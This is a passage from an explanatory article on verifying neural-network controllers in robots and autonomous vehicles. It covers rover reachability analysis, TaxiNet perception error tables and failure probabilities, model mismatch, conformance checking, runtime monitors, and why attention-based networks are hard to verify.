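The other test was a simulated rover driving among obstacles in the dark. Until it switched on its headlights, its position error could grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction, a rate Lin and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They tested a conventional controller and a network trained to imitate it. For the conventional controller, 10,000 random simulations from each grid point missed many unsafe states, probably because random errors tend to cancel out, while worst-case errors push the rover in a consistent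 direction. They also used the values to calculate how long the rover can safely drive with its lights off.

In a simpler test with one obstacle, the set-based tool NNV marked an unsafe region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large. The Hamilton-Jacobi method avoids the wrapping effect because it stores a value at each grid point instead of enclosing a moving set. But like other grid methods, it can handle only a few state variables. The rover's grid had 100 million points for three variables and time. The values are also numerical approximations, so a strict proof would have to bound the grid error too.

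### A table of perception errors

A worst-case bound doesn't account for how often an error occurs. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) accounted for frequency by running TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for taxiing, on 11,108 labelled images and counting how often it gave each estimate for each true heading.

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
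| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for the distance from the centre line. The tables, together with simple discrete models of the steering and the aircraft, define a DTMC that PRISM can check.

In the published model, repeated misestimates can cause a failure. An aircraft on the centre line and heading straight steers right with probability 0.27, mostly because the network has estimated a left heading. Once the aircraft points right, there is a 0.037 probability that further misestimates make it steer right again, past the permitted 35 degrees. The product of these probabilities is about 1%, which is nearly the whole probability of this failure within two steps.

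PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, and the time doesn't depend on the size of the network. To allow for uncertainty in the table, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool that calculates confidence intervals, but it could not get beyond four steps in two hours. For those intervals, they ignored every transition that never occurred in the data. The table has no case of a left heading estimated as right, but with 2,101 images of left headings, the true rate of that error could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence.

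The chain also assumes that the mix of images stays the same. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images by lighting. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues then calculated the worst-case probability of failure over two stretches of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that has at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight.

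| Lighting | Failure probability |
| --- | --- |
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 |

The single table gives a probability ten times too high for bright conditions and far too low for darkness.

Splitting by lighting doesn't remove the assumption that errors are independent from step to step. Like motor faults, perception errors can persist, because a shadow that causes an error in one image is probably still there in the next.

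In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) address another weakness, that one table entry covers a range of states. Suppose a detector finds an obstacle in 95% of images at 10 metres and 75% at 20 metres. An average of 85% for the whole range is too optimistic for a car that is still 20 metres away. They estimate how detection varies within each range, add confidence intervals to account for limited data, and put the resulting bounds into an interval MDP. They prove that the bounds are wide enough with high probability, as long as the data represent the conditions of use. They tested the method on an automatic braking system, with a synthetic detector and with a real one running on simulated images.

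### How a correct proof stops applying

The physics model can be wrong in the same way as the sensor model. Suppose a proof covers the braking car at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the obstacle. At full braking it stops within about 25 metres. On a wet road that limits deceleration to 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres. A 0.3-second delay between taking the image and braking adds 6 metres, so even on a dry road the car would need about 31 metres and hit the obstacle.

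Delay can also make a stable controller unstable. Suppose a controller reads the position x and moves the robot by −1.2x. The next position is −0.2x, so the distance from the goal shrinks to a fifth at every step. If the command instead uses the position from one step earlier, the robot overshoots repeatedly, and its swings grow by about 10% per step on average. A valid Lyapunov function for the model without delay would not show that this robot is stable.

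Ivanov and colleagues modelled the racing car without sideways slip and reported that this made little difference at the top test speed of about 2.4 metres per second. The car can reach about 18 metres per second, and a proof at that speed would need a model of how the tyres lose grip.

### Conformance checking

Conformance checking tests a model against recordings of the real robot. An engineer logs the robot's commands and measures its states independently, for example with motion-capture cameras. For each recorded step, software calculates the set of next states the model allows and checks whether the measured next state is in that set, after allowing for measurement error.

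If the model lets the acceleration deviate from its predicted value by at most 0.1 metres per second squared and the log contains a deviation of 0.15, the model fails the test. The engineer can raise the limit to 0.2 to cover the recorded deviation and repeat the proof, but the enclosures will be wider and the result may be inconclusive.

The same test works for sensors if the true position is known. In the racing car's hallway, the formula might give 1.2 metres for a ray that the lidar measures as 5 metres. A log from one drive past the reflective surfaces would have shown this mismatch before anyone relied on the proof. Katz and colleagues did a related check when they compared generated images with training images, although they used a simulator instead of a camera.

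A weaker conformance check tests only whether each recorded state lies in the reachable set computed for that time. This is enough to transfer a safety proof to the robot, because a robot that stays inside a safe set is safe even if the model is wrong about how it moves there. But the recorded runs were visibly safe, so the check is useful only for what it implies about future runs. If 59 independently sampled runs all conform, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of runs under the same conditions will conform. Ten minutes of driving at 20 steps a second gives 12,000 steps, but neighbouring steps are so similar that they provide far fewer than 12,000 independent samples.

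### Monitors

Conditions can change after the tests, so a robot may also need a monitor that checks the proof's assumptions while the robot operates. A simple monitor repeats the conformance check at every step. Others look for unfamiliar sensor readings. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tests this approach on the simulated racing car, with three or five rays missing or random noise added to the distances.

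Păsăreanu and colleagues added a monitor to TaxiNet that detects patterns of neuron activity associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. About 82% of the images passed, and 76% of the heading estimates from those images were correct, compared with 70% without the monitor. Their model assumes that each image passes or fails independently, so ten failures in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. In fog, many consecutive images could fail, and the aircraft would then abort far more often than the model predicts.

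A monitor also has to react in time. Suppose the racing car's monitor checks ten scans a second and raises a false alarm on 1% of them, or about one every ten seconds. Requiring three suspicious scans in a row would reduce this to about one a day if the false alarms were independent. But three scans take 0.3 seconds, in which the car can travel 0.7 metres, and the wall is only 0.75 metres from the middle of the hallway.

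After an alarm, the robot needs a fallback, such as braking or handing control to a person. Proving the whole system safe therefore also requires proving that the fallback works from every state in which an alarm can occur, including states the robot enters before the monitor reacts.

### Proofs and physical robots

The racing-car experiment is unusually informative because it included controllers without a proof and conditions outside the model. In the docking study, the BlueROV2 started its physical runs only from verified points. The 2025 and 2026 perception studies described above used simulated or recorded sensor data, and none ran the verified controller on a physical robot.

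Newer robot controllers are becoming harder for these methods to verify. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity that makes general-purpose robots viable also limits confidence in them. Akinwande and colleagues measured part of this effect by testing three perception networks in the braking car. Two of the networks use attention, the core mechanism of modern language models, and verifiers bound attention poorly.

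| Perception network | Parameters | Average distance error | Cells proved in about 10 GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.38 m | 120 |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 0.38 m | 55 |
| Large attention network | 1.73 million | 0.17 m | 10 |

The most accurate network is the hardest to verify, so an engineer may have to choose between better perception and a proof.

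Vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, rely heavily on attention and often have billions of parameters. Verification that uses an error bound or a table of perception errors doesn't need to analyse the perception network, so the network's size doesn't matter. But both methods require the network to output an estimate of the robot's state that an engineer can compare with the true state, and a vision-language-action model usually outputs only movements.
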